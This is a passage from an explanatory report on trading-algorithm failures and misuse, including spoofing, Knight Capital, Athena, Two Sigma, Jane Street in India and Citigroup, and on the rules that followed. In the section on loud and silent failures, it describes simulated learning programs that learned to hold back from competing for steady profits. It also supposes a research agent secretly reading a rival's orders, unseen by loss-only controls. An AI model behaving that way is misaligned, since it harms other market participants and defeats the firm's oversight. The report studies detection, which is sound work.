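In April 2015 British authorities arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from home in west London. CFTC (2015) accused him of manipulating the E-mini market by spoofing, which means placing orders intending to cancel them before they trade. A large volume of false sell orders makes other traders expect the price to fall, so they lower their prices and the spoofer can buy cheaply. According to the futures industry association FIA (2015), the authorities said he had used a modified version of commercially available software.

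Berman's account of the inquiry does not mention spoofing. Kirilenko and colleagues could not have seen it because their data covered completed trades, and a successful spoofer's false orders are never executed. However, WNYC's *Trader Charged in Connection with Market 'Flash Crash'* (2015) reported that an exchange official had questioned some of Sarao's trades within weeks of the crash.

Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*, the conduct he admitted lasted from at least January 2009 to at least April 2014. Neither count was for causing the crash, although authorities had alleged that he contributed to it.

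Sarao's false orders may well have made a weak market worse that afternoon. But he spoofed for more than five years and the market crashed like this only once in that time, so spoofing alone does not explain the crash. Investigators have never established how much of the fall was due to Sarao, the mutual fund company's program or the traders who withdrew.

### 1 August 2012: Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American-listed shares, partly for customers and partly with its own money. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a program cost the firm more than $460 million in one morning.

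The program, called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It might turn a "parent" order for 1,000 shares into ten "child" orders for 100 each. An old feature of SMARS, Power Peg, had a counter that added up the shares bought or sold and stopped the child orders once the parent was complete.

Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. If anyone had run Power Peg after that, it would not have stopped when it should have.

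In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring anyone to do so.

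The first sign came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when a Knight system started sending staff automatic e-mails that referred to SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

When trading began, seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth the reused flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Another part of Knight's software recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this on to SMARS. SMARS sent millions of child orders for 212 parent orders. In about 45 minutes, these resulted in 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 trades a second, totalling more than 397 million shares.

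When the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. The limit was not connected to any system that could block an order. The monitoring screen did not display limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the trades came from.

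SMARS stayed connected to the market while they searched for the fault. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers still had the old Power Peg code, and further customer orders activated it there too.

By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of 80 stocks it did not want and sold short about $3.15 billion of 74 others. The prices of 37 of these stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them.

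Staff noticed the unwanted trades almost immediately, but the missing server code went undetected for days and the broken counter for seven years. Noticing the trades did not help much, because nobody had clear instructions about when to disconnect the system.

The SEC published its explanation in October 2013, more than fourteen months after the event. Its account is much more exact than the explanations of 2007 and 2010 because the SEC could draw on Knight's internal messages, code history and procedures. The order was part of a settlement in which Knight paid $12 million without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). The order leaves out when Knight's staff identified the cause and how they stopped the trading.

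Knight had missed the danger in its own reviews. Staff had listed the firm's existing controls and checked that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In a smaller accident in October 2011, a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not check whether others could send mistaken orders.

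### Loud and silent failures

These failures were loud, meaning that they moved prices enough for other traders to notice or quickly cost the firm a lot of its own money. Knight's failure did both. The flash crash showed up in prices everywhere. The losses of August 2007 were obvious to the funds but hardly visible in the main share index for the first two days.

Some malfunctions give no sign that anything is wrong. Knight's broken counter caused no visible trouble from 2005 until the morning someone switched Power Peg back on. Other silent failures make money. In the simulated markets described earlier, programs that learned to hold back from competing earned steady extra profits, and a firm looking at its accounts would have seen only a successful strategy. The American government said Sarao made about $40 million trading the E-mini between 2010 and 2014, though not necessarily all of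 it by spoofing.

Firms examine losses more closely than profits, and some build this into their software. One of Knight's trading groups had an automatic shutdown that stopped certain strategies when they passed their profit-and-loss limits. A control that reacts only to losses won't stop a program that makes money for a bad reason. Suppose a research agent found a way to read a rival's orders before they reached the exchange. Its forecasts and profits would improve, and the rival might suspect something before the firm did.

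Cases like these are a poor guide to how often trading systems fail, because investigators started with a crash or a large loss and worked backwards. Failures that caused neither were unlikely to enter the record. Even with a crash to investigate and the power to demand records, American regulators took nearly five years to bring a case against Sarao. They would have learned of a silent failure only if someone had told them or they had found it by inspecting the firm.

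## How did misuse of trading algorithms and models come to light?

Deliberate misuse of a trading algorithm can be harder to notice than a silent malfunction, because the software works as somebody intended and engineers have no fault to find. People at Athena Capital Research knew about the algorithm, and people at Two Sigma knew about the weakness in its models, years before the American regulator acted. India's regulator has accused Jane Street of manipulating a share index, which the firm denies. That inquiry began after Jane Street sued former traders to protect a trading strategy.

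### Athena and the last two seconds of trading

Athena was a small high-frequency trading firm in New York with about $40 million in assets. The SEC (2014) found that Athena had used an algorithm it called Gravy to manipulate the closing prices of thousands of Nasdaq-listed stocks from June to December 2009. It was the agency's first manipulation case against a high-frequency trading firm.

Nasdaq ends each day with an auction that sets every share's closing price. Investors can send orders that trade only in that auction. Ten minutes before the 4 p.m. close, Nasdaq announces whether each share has a surplus of buy or sell orders, and how large it is. Katten's *High-Frequency Trading Firm Pays US $1 Million for Serving Too Much "Gravy"* (2014) explains how Athena used this announcement.

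Suppose the auction has orders to buy 10,000 more shares than are for sale, and the price is $20.00. Athena would place an order to sell 10,000 shares in the auction, then buy 10,000 in ordinary trading before it started. The sell order was useful because the auction was short of sellers, but Athena manipulated the price by doing most of its buying in the last two seconds, when there were too few other orders to absorb it. Suppose it buys 4,000 shares gradually at $20.00 and 6,000 in those two seconds at an average of $20.03, which lifts the price to $20.05. If the auction settles at that price, Athena receives $200,500 for shares that cost $200,180. The $320 profit comes from the auction's buyers, who pay five cents a share more than the price a few minutes earlier.

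Athena did this on almost every trading day. In the seconds before the close, its trades made up more than 70% of Nasdaq's volume in the affected shares, most of which it otherwise hardly traded. It also wrote algorithms called Collars to get its auction orders ahead of its rivals'. Eventually more than 98% of those orders were at least partly filled.

Athena's employees knew what the algorithm did to prices. In internal emails they called it "owning the game", and one manager described a buying pattern with "a crescendo at the end". According to JD Supra, a manager also wrote about a "golden goose" after a regulatory alert. The SEC cited many such emails to show that Athena had acted knowingly. A learning program that found the same pattern by trial and error would leave no such emails as evidence.

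Athena paid $1 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC did not make it give up its profits or stop trading. *SEC Announces First-Ever Market Manipulation Case Against High-Frequency Trading Firm* (Carberry, Little and Pell, 2014) offered two possible explanations for the delay of about five years: the huge volume of trading data had slowed the regulators down, or the SEC had only recently started paying attention to such firms. The SEC thanked FINRA for its help but did not disclose what had prompted the investigation, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

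### Two Sigma: employees reported the weakness, and it stayed open

Two Sigma manages more than $60 billion and uses models to help decide what to buy and sell for its clients. In January 2025, the SEC (2025) announced that the firm had settled charges that it failed to address known weaknesses in those models.

Two Sigma stored the code of its live trading models in a secure file called the Jar, which only its engineering team could update. But the parameters of some models were in a database that other employees could freely change, according to Global Trading's *Two Sigma fined US$90m by SEC over trading model scandal*. A very simple model might calculate:

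forecast = *a* × recent price change + *b* × change in earnings

The formula is the code, and *a* and *b* are the parameters. An employee who cannot edit the formula can still reverse the effect of recent prices by changing *a* from 0.2 to −0.2. In a neural network, almost everything the model has learned is in the parameters, so restricting access to only the code protects very little.

A couple of Two Sigma employees had flagged the problem by March 2019, Investment Executive reported. The firm fixed it in August 2023. In the meantime, model developer Jian Wu secretly altered at least 14 models he had created or helped create, according to the SEC complaint described in FX News Group's *SEC charges quantitative model developer with defrauding Two Sigma*. The alleged changes began in November 2021 and continued for 21 months.

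The altered models led Two Sigma to make trades it would not otherwise have made. Some clients' funds earned about $165 million less than they should have, and the firm repaid that sum during the investigation. Other funds earned over $400 million more than they should have, according to the SEC's order. Clients therefore gained overall, so the firm's total returns would have shown little sign of the problem. To notice it, someone had to compare the live parameters with the approved ones, or ask why particular funds were doing unexpectedly well or badly.

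Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties and, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two Sigma Waited Four Years to Fix Known Flaw, SEC Alleges* (2025), neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The charges also covered the firm's failure to supervise the researcher, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for January 2025*. Bloomberg had reported the researcher's story in 2023, more than a year before the SEC announced its case.

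In September 2025 the SEC sued Wu, alleging that he had manipulated the models to collect millions of dollars in pay. Federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged him the same day with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering.

The main charge against Two Sigma was that it had breached its duty to its clients, so the SEC could not bring the same charge against a proprietary trading firm. If an employee altered such a firm's models in the same way, the owners would bear the losses. They would still want to catch the employee but might prefer to do so quietly.

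### What India's regulator alleges against Jane Street

On 3 July 2025 SEBI temporarily barred four Jane Street companies from Indian securities markets and ordered them to hand over ₹4,843.57 crore (about $554 million, according to Kansal, 2025) in alleged unlawful gains. The National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025) reproduces SEBI's 105 pages of reasoning.

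The case concerns options on Bank Nifty, an index of 12 Indian bank shares. A call option gains value when the index rises, and a put option gains value when it falls. An option's final value depends on the index on the day the option expires. Trading in the options far exceeds trading in the shares. On 17 January 2024, an expiry day, options turnover was 353 times the turnover in the 12 banks' shares, measured by exposure to the index. About 1.6 million people and firms traded the options, while only 4,675 traded the shares of all three of the largest banks in the index.

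A trader who moves the relatively small share market can therefore change prices in the huge options market. SEBI alleged that Jane Street did this in two stages on 17 January. The index had opened sharply lower after disappointing results from HDFC Bank. Between 9:15 and 11:47 a.m., Jane Street bought ₹4,370 crore (about $500 million) of the banks' shares and futures. This supported the index, which made put options cheaper and call options more expensive. Jane Street also bought puts and sold calls, and this bet on a falling index was 7.3 times as large as its purchases of shares and futures. From 11:49 until the close, it sold nearly all the shares and futures, which pushed the index down and made the options bet profitable.

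Suppose a trader buys $100 of shares, pushing their price up 1%, and loses $1 when the price falls back. If the trader also holds a $730 bet that the price will fall, the same 1% drop earns $7.30, for a net profit of $6.30. SEBI calculated that Jane Street made ₹735 crore (about $84 million) on Bank Nifty options that day.

SEBI found this pattern on 15 of the 18 days it analysed between January 2023 and March 2025. It alleged that on the other three, Jane Street had traded heavily near the end of the day to push the index's closing level in favour of its options, much as Athena had pushed the closing prices of single shares.

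### How strong is the evidence?

SEBI tried to measure how much Jane Street had pushed prices up. It added up the differences between the price of each Jane Street purchase and the price of the trade before it. ICICI Bank's shares fell by ₹6.45 that morning. By this method, Jane Street had pushed them up by ₹1,652.85 and everyone else had pushed them down by ₹1,659.30, though a share never cost more than about ₹1,008. The same method showed Jane Street pushing the index up by 49,047.61 points, which is more than the index's entire value.

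Those figures cannot show where the index would have been without Jane Street. For example, sellers might offer a share at $10.01 while buyers bid $10.00. If one trader buying at $10.01 alternates with another selling at $10.00, each purchase is one cent above the sale before it. After 1,000 purchases, SEBI's method attributes a $10 price rise to the buyer, even though the price has not moved. The calculation does show that Jane Street often paid the asking price instead of waiting for a lower one.

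Other parts of the order are more persuasive. Jane Street accounted for 15% to 25% of all trading in nearly every bank share it bought that morning, and was by far the largest net buyer of those shares as a group. In the first eight minutes, it bought ₹572 crore of shares and futures in the six biggest banks, and the index rose by about 600 points. Some of that rise may have been an ordinary rebound, because the index had just opened more than 1,500 points down.

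Jane Street told staff in July 2025 that it had been doing basic index arbitrage, which means profiting from a gap between two prices for the same thing. If option prices imply an index of 47,000 while share prices put it at 46,500, a trader can buy the shares, bet against the index through options and gain as the prices converge. Arbitrageurs hold both positions at once, and their trading helps keep the two markets in line.

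But an arbitrageur normally holds positions of about equal size on each side. Jane Street's options bet was more than seven times as large as its share purchases, so arbitrage between the two could explain only a small part of the bet. The firm might have had another reason to expect a fall, and betting on a fall is legal, so the dispute is mostly about why it bought the shares. SEBI based its findings on trading patterns, whereas the SEC also had Athena's emails.

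### A lawsuit about a secret strategy

SEBI's inquiry started with Jane Street's effort to keep an options strategy secret. In April 2024 the firm sued a rival, Millennium, and two traders who had moved there, accusing them of taking the highly profitable strategy. Jane Street did not want to name the market in public, but a court hearing revealed that it was India. After SEBI issued its order, *Sebi unravels Jane Street’s ‘sinister’ trades* remarked that the lawsuit "may have seemed like a good idea."

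SEBI's chronology begins that April, with press reports about the lawsuit. In July SEBI asked the National Stock Exchange to look for market abuse. It met Jane Street in August and received a written explanation of the trades. The exchange delivered its report in November. In December SEBI noticed unusual volatility on days when index options expired, and saw that a few traders repeatedly took by far the largest risks on those days. It then set up a team to examine this more closely.

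By 4 February 2025 the team had concluded that Jane Street appeared to be breaking the rules. Two days later, on SEBI's instructions, the exchange warned the firm to stop taking such large positions and avoid certain trading patterns. SEBI alleged that Jane Street was still running very large positions in May, despite the warning and its own commitments to the exchange. The order followed seven weeks later, fifteen months after the first press reports.

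SEBI had access to much of the evidence throughout, because it and the exchange could obtain every trade on the exchange, with the name of the account. But the alleged scheme was visible only to someone who combined trades in shares, futures and options, and treated four Jane Street companies as one trader. SEBI first identified these companies by the janestreet.com address they had given when they opened their accounts. An inspector who looked only at shares would have seen a large buyer that lost money. Between January 2023 and March 2025, Jane Street lost ₹7,687 crore on Indian shares and futures and made ₹43,289 crore on index options.

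SEBI started with the 30 days on which Jane Street had made the most from Bank Nifty options, kept the 19 on which options expired, and examined trading on those days minute by minute. This narrowed the list to 17 days, and SEBI added one more from its earlier review. SEBI stressed that it used profit only to find trades worth examining, and that profit by itself was no sign of illegality. A search like this can find profitable misuse that a firm's own loss limits would miss, but it would not find manipulation that earned modest sums on ordinary days.

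SEBI had already been asking questions about Jane Street for eight months by the time of the December surveillance findings, though those findings might eventually have led it to the firm without the lawsuit. Press reports may not have been the only thing that prompted SEBI's questions. According to Legal60's *SAT deliberates on SEBI versus Jane Street case*, Jane Street has sought SEBI's correspondence with a whistleblower, Mayank Bansal, whom the chronology does not mention.

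### Jane Street's appeal

When the order was issued, Jane Street said it was "committed to operating in compliance with all regulations" (Fortune, 2025). According to a circular from the National Stock Exchange of India, the firm could trade in India again once it had put the disputed sum into an escrow account, where neither side can spend it while the case continues.

In September 2025 Jane Street appealed to the Securities Appellate Tribunal, which reviews SEBI's decisions. The firm accused SEBI of bias and of withholding crucial documents (Tiwari, *Jane Street files appeal in SAT, says Sebi probe 'biased, pre-determined'*). It also argues that the authorities had already looked into its trading and found no manipulation (Kochuveedan, 2026, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*).

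The exchange's first assessment offers the firm only limited support because, according to Outlook Business' *Sebi vs Jane Street*, it covered trades in just a handful of shares during the first hour of trading. The article also cited a report that SEBI had since extended its inquiry to more securities and longer periods, and suspected manipulation on a much larger scale.

Jane Street again denied manipulating the market when the tribunal heard arguments in autumn 2026, Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026) reported on 5 October. The next day, SEBI told the tribunal that the firm had enough material to answer the allegations and should explain its trading conduct instead of asking for more documents, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing* (2026).

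Jane Street wants order logs showing times, prices, quantities and the traders on the other side. SEBI replied that it had supplied everything it relied on. It had removed the other traders' names because it did not accuse them of colluding with the firm. On 21 October the tribunal reserved its order for a later date, Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reported. The ruling will decide which records Jane Street can see, but not whether the firm manipulated the index. SEBI describes the case as still under investigation.

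### Contracts that discouraged employees from reporting

At Athena and Two Sigma, employees had the crucial information long before regulators did. American law encourages such employees to report what they know. If a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC can pay the whistleblower 10% to 30% of the money collected. Since 2011 an SEC rule has also prohibited anyone from hindering reports of possible securities violations, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement.

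Quantitative firms rely heavily on confidentiality agreements because departing researchers can take valuable strategies with them. In September 2023 the SEC charged the quantitative hedge fund D. E. Shaw with breaking the SEC's whistleblower protection rule. D. E. Shaw had required new employees to promise not to disclose confidential information to anyone outside the firm, with no exception for reporting possible violations to the SEC. To receive deferred pay and other benefits, about 400 departing employees also had to sign a statement that they had not complained to any government agency.

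D. E. Shaw told its staff in 2017 that they were free to talk to regulators and corrected its employment agreement in 2019, but it did not correct the declaration for departing employees until June 2023. The firm settled for $10 million.

According to InvestmentNews' *NYC advisors ignored vulnerabilities in models for four years, fined $90M* (2025), the SEC found that Two Sigma had similarly made departing employees state that they had not filed a complaint with a government agency. Someone who had already reported the open database to the SEC would have had to sign a false statement, give up the money, or tell the firm about the complaint. Refusing to sign would have made the firm suspicious. An employee still deciding whether to report would have known they would face this choice.

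The SEC does not have to show that such a contract silenced anyone, and nobody can count how many reports, if any, these contracts prevented. The cases show that two leading quantitative firms, both registered with the SEC as investment advisers, used these terms for years after the SEC had banned them.

Even a perfectly drafted contract would leave a gap in protection for employees who report AI safety risks. The SEC's whistleblower rules cover possible breaches of securities law, such as manipulating markets or misleading clients. A researcher who discovered that a trading firm's model could help design a weapon might have no such breach to report. California's AI law protects some employees who report such dangers, but only at the developers it covers.

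### How long the cases took to surface

The table measures each delay from the start of the failure or misconduct. For Jane Street, it uses January 2023, the start of the period that SEBI examined, though the alleged conduct could have begun earlier.

| Case | Who noticed first | Detection lag | Time until the public knew | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative funds, August 2007 | The funds, from their losses | About a week, longer if the selling began in July | Days; first detailed explanation after six weeks | None |
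| Flash crash, May 2010 | Anyone watching prices | Minutes | Minutes; official explanation after almost five months | None for the crash itself |
| Sarao's spoofing, from 2009 | An exchange official questioned some trades | About 16 months | Over six years | Criminal conviction |
| Knight Capital, August 2012 | Knight's staff | Minutes for the trades; days for the missing code; seven years for the broken counter | The same day; full explanation after 14 months | $12 million |
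| Athena, 2009 | Its own staff knew; first outsider not disclosed | Not disclosed | Over five years | $1 million |
| Two Sigma's altered models, from 2021 | Employees had flagged the weakness by March 2019 | Up to 21 months | About two years | $90 million, plus $165 million repaid |
| Jane Street in India (alleged), from 2023 | SEBI, after press reports; possibly a whistleblower | About 15 months | 15 months for the strategy; 30 for the allegations | ₹4,843.57 crore in escrow; no final decision |
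| D. E. Shaw's agreements | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Over six years after the firm's own 2017 guidance | $10 million |

In the cases whose beginnings are known, the first signs of a problem were losses, strange prices, suspicious trades, warnings from staff or press reports about a lawsuit. No supervisor in these cases discovered the problem by inspecting a model. A tip may also have started the Athena case, but the public might not know because the SEC normally keeps whistleblowers' identities secret.

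The table includes only discovered cases, so typical delays are probably longer than those shown. Suppose 100 schemes began in 2020, and investigators find 20 after two years, 30 after eight years and never find the other 50. A table compiled in 2026 would include only the first 20, all with a delay of two years. The next 30 would be missing until 2028, and the other 50 would never appear.

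## What rules followed, and did they prevent repeats?

Regulators found few of these problems quickly, and a faulty program can do damage in minutes. Most of the trading rules American and European authorities have introduced since 2010 therefore rely on automatic limits on the orders a program can send or on how far prices can move.

### Checks before an order leaves the broker

Every order sent to an American stock exchange carries the identification code of a broker with access to that exchange. Some brokers used to let customers, such as hedge funds, send orders under the broker's code without routing them through the broker's systems. When nobody checked the orders first, traders called the arrangement "naked access". The broker was legally responsible for these orders even though it might never have seen them.

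The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced the Market Access Rule, or Rule 15c3-5, to end this practice. It gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, the orders add up to:

1,000 × 120 × 300 × $20 = $720 million

Under the rule, a broker's systems must check each order before it goes out and block any that looks mistaken or would take the broker or a customer over a preset credit or capital limit. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself and cannot rely on a customer's assurances. It must review them every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

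The rule also covers brokers that trade with their own money, including many proprietary trading firms. A firm that isn't a broker has to trade through one and is subject to that broker's checks. But the rule covers only securities, so it would not have applied to the E-mini futures at the centre of the flash crash.

Knight Capital had to comply with most of the rule from July 2011 and with the rest from that November, eight months before its trading failure. Knight checked orders before they entered SMARS, the program that split them up. But according to the SEC, it had no adequate check on the orders that came out, such as comparing them with those that went in. That comparison would have shown that 212 incoming orders had produced millions of outgoing ones.

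One control limited an order's price to within 9.5% of the best price in the market. It did not apply to orders that arrived early for the opening auction, as those 212 had. Knight also had no firm-wide capital limit that could automatically block an order. Its chief executive had signed a certificate for 2012, but it did not state that the controls complied with the rule.

Knight was breaking the rule when it lost the money, and its annual review and certificate had not revealed the breach. Knight was the first firm the SEC punished under the rule.

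The rule also lets each broker choose its own limits, so a broker can have its checks in the right place and still make them useless. In 2016 Merrill Lynch paid $12.5 million after setting limits "so high that it rendered them ineffective", according to the SEC, as quoted in FindKnowDo's *SEC Settles Charges with Firm for Market Access Rule Violations*. One limit allowed a single order for 5 million shares of a stock that traded only about 79,000 shares a day on average. The SEC blamed Merrill's controls for at least 15 market disruptions, starting in late 2012, months after Knight's failure.

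The SEC has since charged a broker's chief executive personally over the annual certificate. FindKnowDo's *SEC Settles Charges against Broker-Dealer Personnel for Violating Market Structure Rules* reports that this was the first such charge and that the executive had not made reasonable inquiries about the firm's annual review.

### Price bands and trading halts

A broker's checks do little against a crash in which many programs sell at once and each order looks normal. Exchanges deal with this by restricting prices or stopping trading.

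In June 2010, a month after the flash crash, American exchanges began pausing trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share that moved 10% within five minutes. The pause started only after somebody had traded at the bad price. In 2013 the exchanges began replacing it with price bands, which prevent such trades. For most large companies, the band is 5% either side of the average price over the past five minutes. If that average is $50, nobody can trade below $47.50 or above $52.50. If offers to sell at $47.50 are still unfilled after 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

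American exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts, known as circuit breakers, after the crash of October 1987. They did not stop trading in the flash crash, because the lowest threshold was then a 10% fall. Under thresholds in force since 2013, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 halts trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall halts it again, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day.

The bands were severely tested on 24 August 2015, when share prices plunged at the opening. Exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds (funds whose own shares trade on an exchange). The bands prevented trades at absurd prices like one cent, which had happened in 2010. But many funds still traded far below the value of their holdings. Traders value such a fund by adding up the prices of the shares it holds, and they could not tell what it was worth when some of those shares had stopped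 trading.

The market-wide halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Prices kept falling after the first halts, though nobody can know how far they would have fallen otherwise.

Some economists think circuit breakers can make a fall worse. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, presents a mathematical model in which investors know that a halt will stop them from trading, so they become more eager to sell as the price approaches the threshold. This makes a halt more likely, a pattern economists call the magnet effect.

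China's new system for halting trading seemed to worsen a sell-off in January 2016. It paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall, which gave investors a strong reason to sell quickly once trading resumed after a pause. The market closed early on two of the system's first four days, and regulators then suspended it. But Chinese shares were already under pressure, so the system was probably not the only cause.

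The best evidence for halts is the five-second pause in E-mini trading in 2010, after which the price began to recover. These cases suggest that a halt helps most when prices have fallen because buyers briefly withdrew, and least when investors are reacting to bad news. A halt works the same way whether a person, a simple program or a neural network caused the fall, but it doesn't prevent manipulation that moves a price by only five cents.

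### Regulation SCI leaves out the traders

In 2012 Nasdaq's systems mishandled Facebook's first day of trading, and Knight's failure followed less than three months later. The SEC adopted Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity) in 2014. It requires exchanges, clearing houses and large alternative trading platforms to test their systems, review them each year, maintain backups and promptly tell the SEC about serious faults.

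Regulation SCI does not cover brokers or proprietary trading firms unless they run a large trading platform. It would require an exchange that found old code like Power Peg sending out orders to report the fault to the SEC, but would not require the same of a broker in Knight's position.

### Europe's rules on testing

The European Union regulated the software in more detail. Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment markets, has applied since January 2018. A technical standard called RTS 6, which Britain kept after leaving the EU, sets out the details. Article 17 also applies to proprietary trading firms that are members of an exchange, even if they don't need an investment firm licence.

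Under RTS 6, a firm must test an algorithm before using it and again after any material change. It must check that the algorithm communicates properly with the exchange and that the firm's systems can handle twice the busiest volume of the past six months. The firm must also automatically check each order's price, value and number of shares before sending it, and limit how many messages it sends and how many times a strategy can repeat before a person has to switch it back on.

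While the algorithm trades, both the trader and an independent risk team must watch it, and alerts must reach them within five seconds. The firm must also have a kill function that can cancel all its waiting orders at once. Every year it must assess its own algorithms, controls and management, and write a validation report that senior managers approve.

These tests are meant to show that an algorithm will trade in an orderly way, and they don't cover what else the underlying model can do. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) explains that software that only alerts a trader to an opportunity does not count as algorithmic trading, provided no algorithm carries out the trade. A model whose forecasts feed an automated strategy does count. An AI agent that designs strategies but never sets the terms of an order would probably fall outside the definition, although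 the programs it wrote would be covered.

### A $444 billion typing error

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading company wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the box for units of a share index instead of the one for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order was for $444 billion.

According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader then looked at a field that normally showed the order's value, but the price feed behind it had failed. The software used −1 as the price and displayed −58 million, which looked close enough to the expected number. Other fields showed the correct total.

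A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could dismiss the pop-up without reading the rest. One warning, at the bottom of the list, was supposed to appear whenever a basket of shares exceeded $100 million. Without the price feed, it showed only that the software could not find the value.

The warnings included soft blocks, which a trader can override, and 65 hard blocks, which a trader cannot. The table shows how much each layer of controls stopped.

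| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped part of it | 65 | $248 billion |
| The rest reached the trading algorithm | 284 | $196 billion |
| The algorithm's controls suspended most of these | 242 | $163 billion |
| The others could trade until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $33 billion |

The FCA puts the amount that reached the algorithm slightly lower, at $189 billion. Both regulators agree that Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake and that several European indices fell sharply at the same time.

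A hard block on the value of the whole basket would have stopped the entire trade. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a block for about nine years. In London, the hard limit was $2 billion for each share, which the firm later cut to $250 million. Another control suspended orders in a share once its price had moved 15%. Staff had raised that threshold from 5% during the turmoil of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since.

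The system reported 284 unusually large orders within six seconds, but the people who received the alerts did not act on them in time. The team that normally watched for these alerts was on holiday, and the person covering for it did not pass them on. Colleagues on that desk searched the news for the reason prices were falling, unaware that their own firm was selling. The trader spotted the mistake about 11 minutes after entering the order, while checking a colleague's work, and needed several attempts to cancel it. A second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 other alerts, and that team sent its first e-mail 20 minutes after the cancellation.

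The controls stopped most of the damage, so Citigroup sold only about 0.3% of what the trader had entered. But Citigroup's auditors had already reported in 2020 that nobody was monitoring how traders overrode soft blocks. The PRA had criticised the firm's controls every year from 2018 to 2021 without getting the problem fixed in time.

### A closer repeat of Knight

A less famous incident at Citigroup in May 2021 resembles Knight's failure more closely. That January, the business had asked technicians to switch off some checks in its order router because another system already performed them. A software bug also switched off others, including the one that detected duplicate orders.

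In May the router began sending about 600 orders a second for a single share. The exchange noticed first, because the check that would have raised an alarm inside Citigroup was missing. By the time staff stopped the router, it had generated 1,066,493 orders, which would take about half an hour at the reported rate.

As at Knight, Citigroup staff had changed one part of the system without finding out how that affected the rest. The bank tested its systems separately and did not follow an order through all of them. An internal audit in November 2020 had judged the automatic pre-trade checks effective. That may have been right at the time, but a change a few weeks or months later made the finding useless. An annual review can miss faults like this for much of a year.

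Citigroup agreed to pay the PRA £33.9 million and the FCA £27.8 million in 2024, two years after the $444 billion order. The case was the PRA's first under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA.

### What supervisors did next

The May 2022 crash hit Nordic markets especially hard. In 2024 ESMA and the national authorities responded by reviewing pre-trade controls across the EU. They found that most firms had the controls, but practices differed and were not always robust.

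ESMA published its briefing in February 2026, nearly four years after the crash, and several passages address what had gone wrong at Citigroup and Knight. Under the briefing, a limit that a trader can override does not count as a hard block, and overriding a soft block should take some effort, such as retyping the order. Firms should also add up the small orders that come from a large one, so that a program stuck in a loop cannot exceed the original amount. ESMA (2026) described the briefing as non-binding, but supervisors can use it to judge whether a firm meets the binding rules.

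The briefing also covers AI, which MiFID II and RTS 6 do not specifically mention. ESMA suggests that firms consider retesting an algorithm after retraining a machine learning component. It warns that many small updates can add up to a big change that nobody has tested. This matters at firms that often retrain their models as markets shift.

In Britain, the FCA's 2025 review found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten trading firms it examined, but other protections varied between firms. Some firms ran unsophisticated simulations or tested few market scenarios. Some had left parts of RTS 6 out of their self-assessments. At others, staff looked for market abuse mostly after the trades rather than while testing the algorithm.

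The FCA based these conclusions on firms' self-assessments, supporting documents, a data request and meetings. It did not report testing any firm's controls with a bad order, so "adequate" is a fairly weak finding. Citigroup's documents had also described some of its controls as effective.

The FCA's follow-up to its review was light. *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), its reply to a freedom of information request, shows that it asked two firms for attestations, which are formal statements that a firm has done what the regulator wants. By September 2025, a month after publishing the review, the FCA had made no further data requests.

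Dutch supervision matters because several large trading firms, including Optiver, are based in Amsterdam. The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, planned to collect validation reports from some firms and banks in the third quarter of 2026, with AI as one of its priorities. The AFM's *Expectations for the use of algorithmic trading further clarified* (2026) states that trading algorithms should be explainable and auditable. In a separate report, *AI in Capital Markets*, the AFM asks whether supervisors need new powers in case interactions between models disrupt markets.

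### Rules that never took effect

In the United States, three attempts to widen the rules failed.

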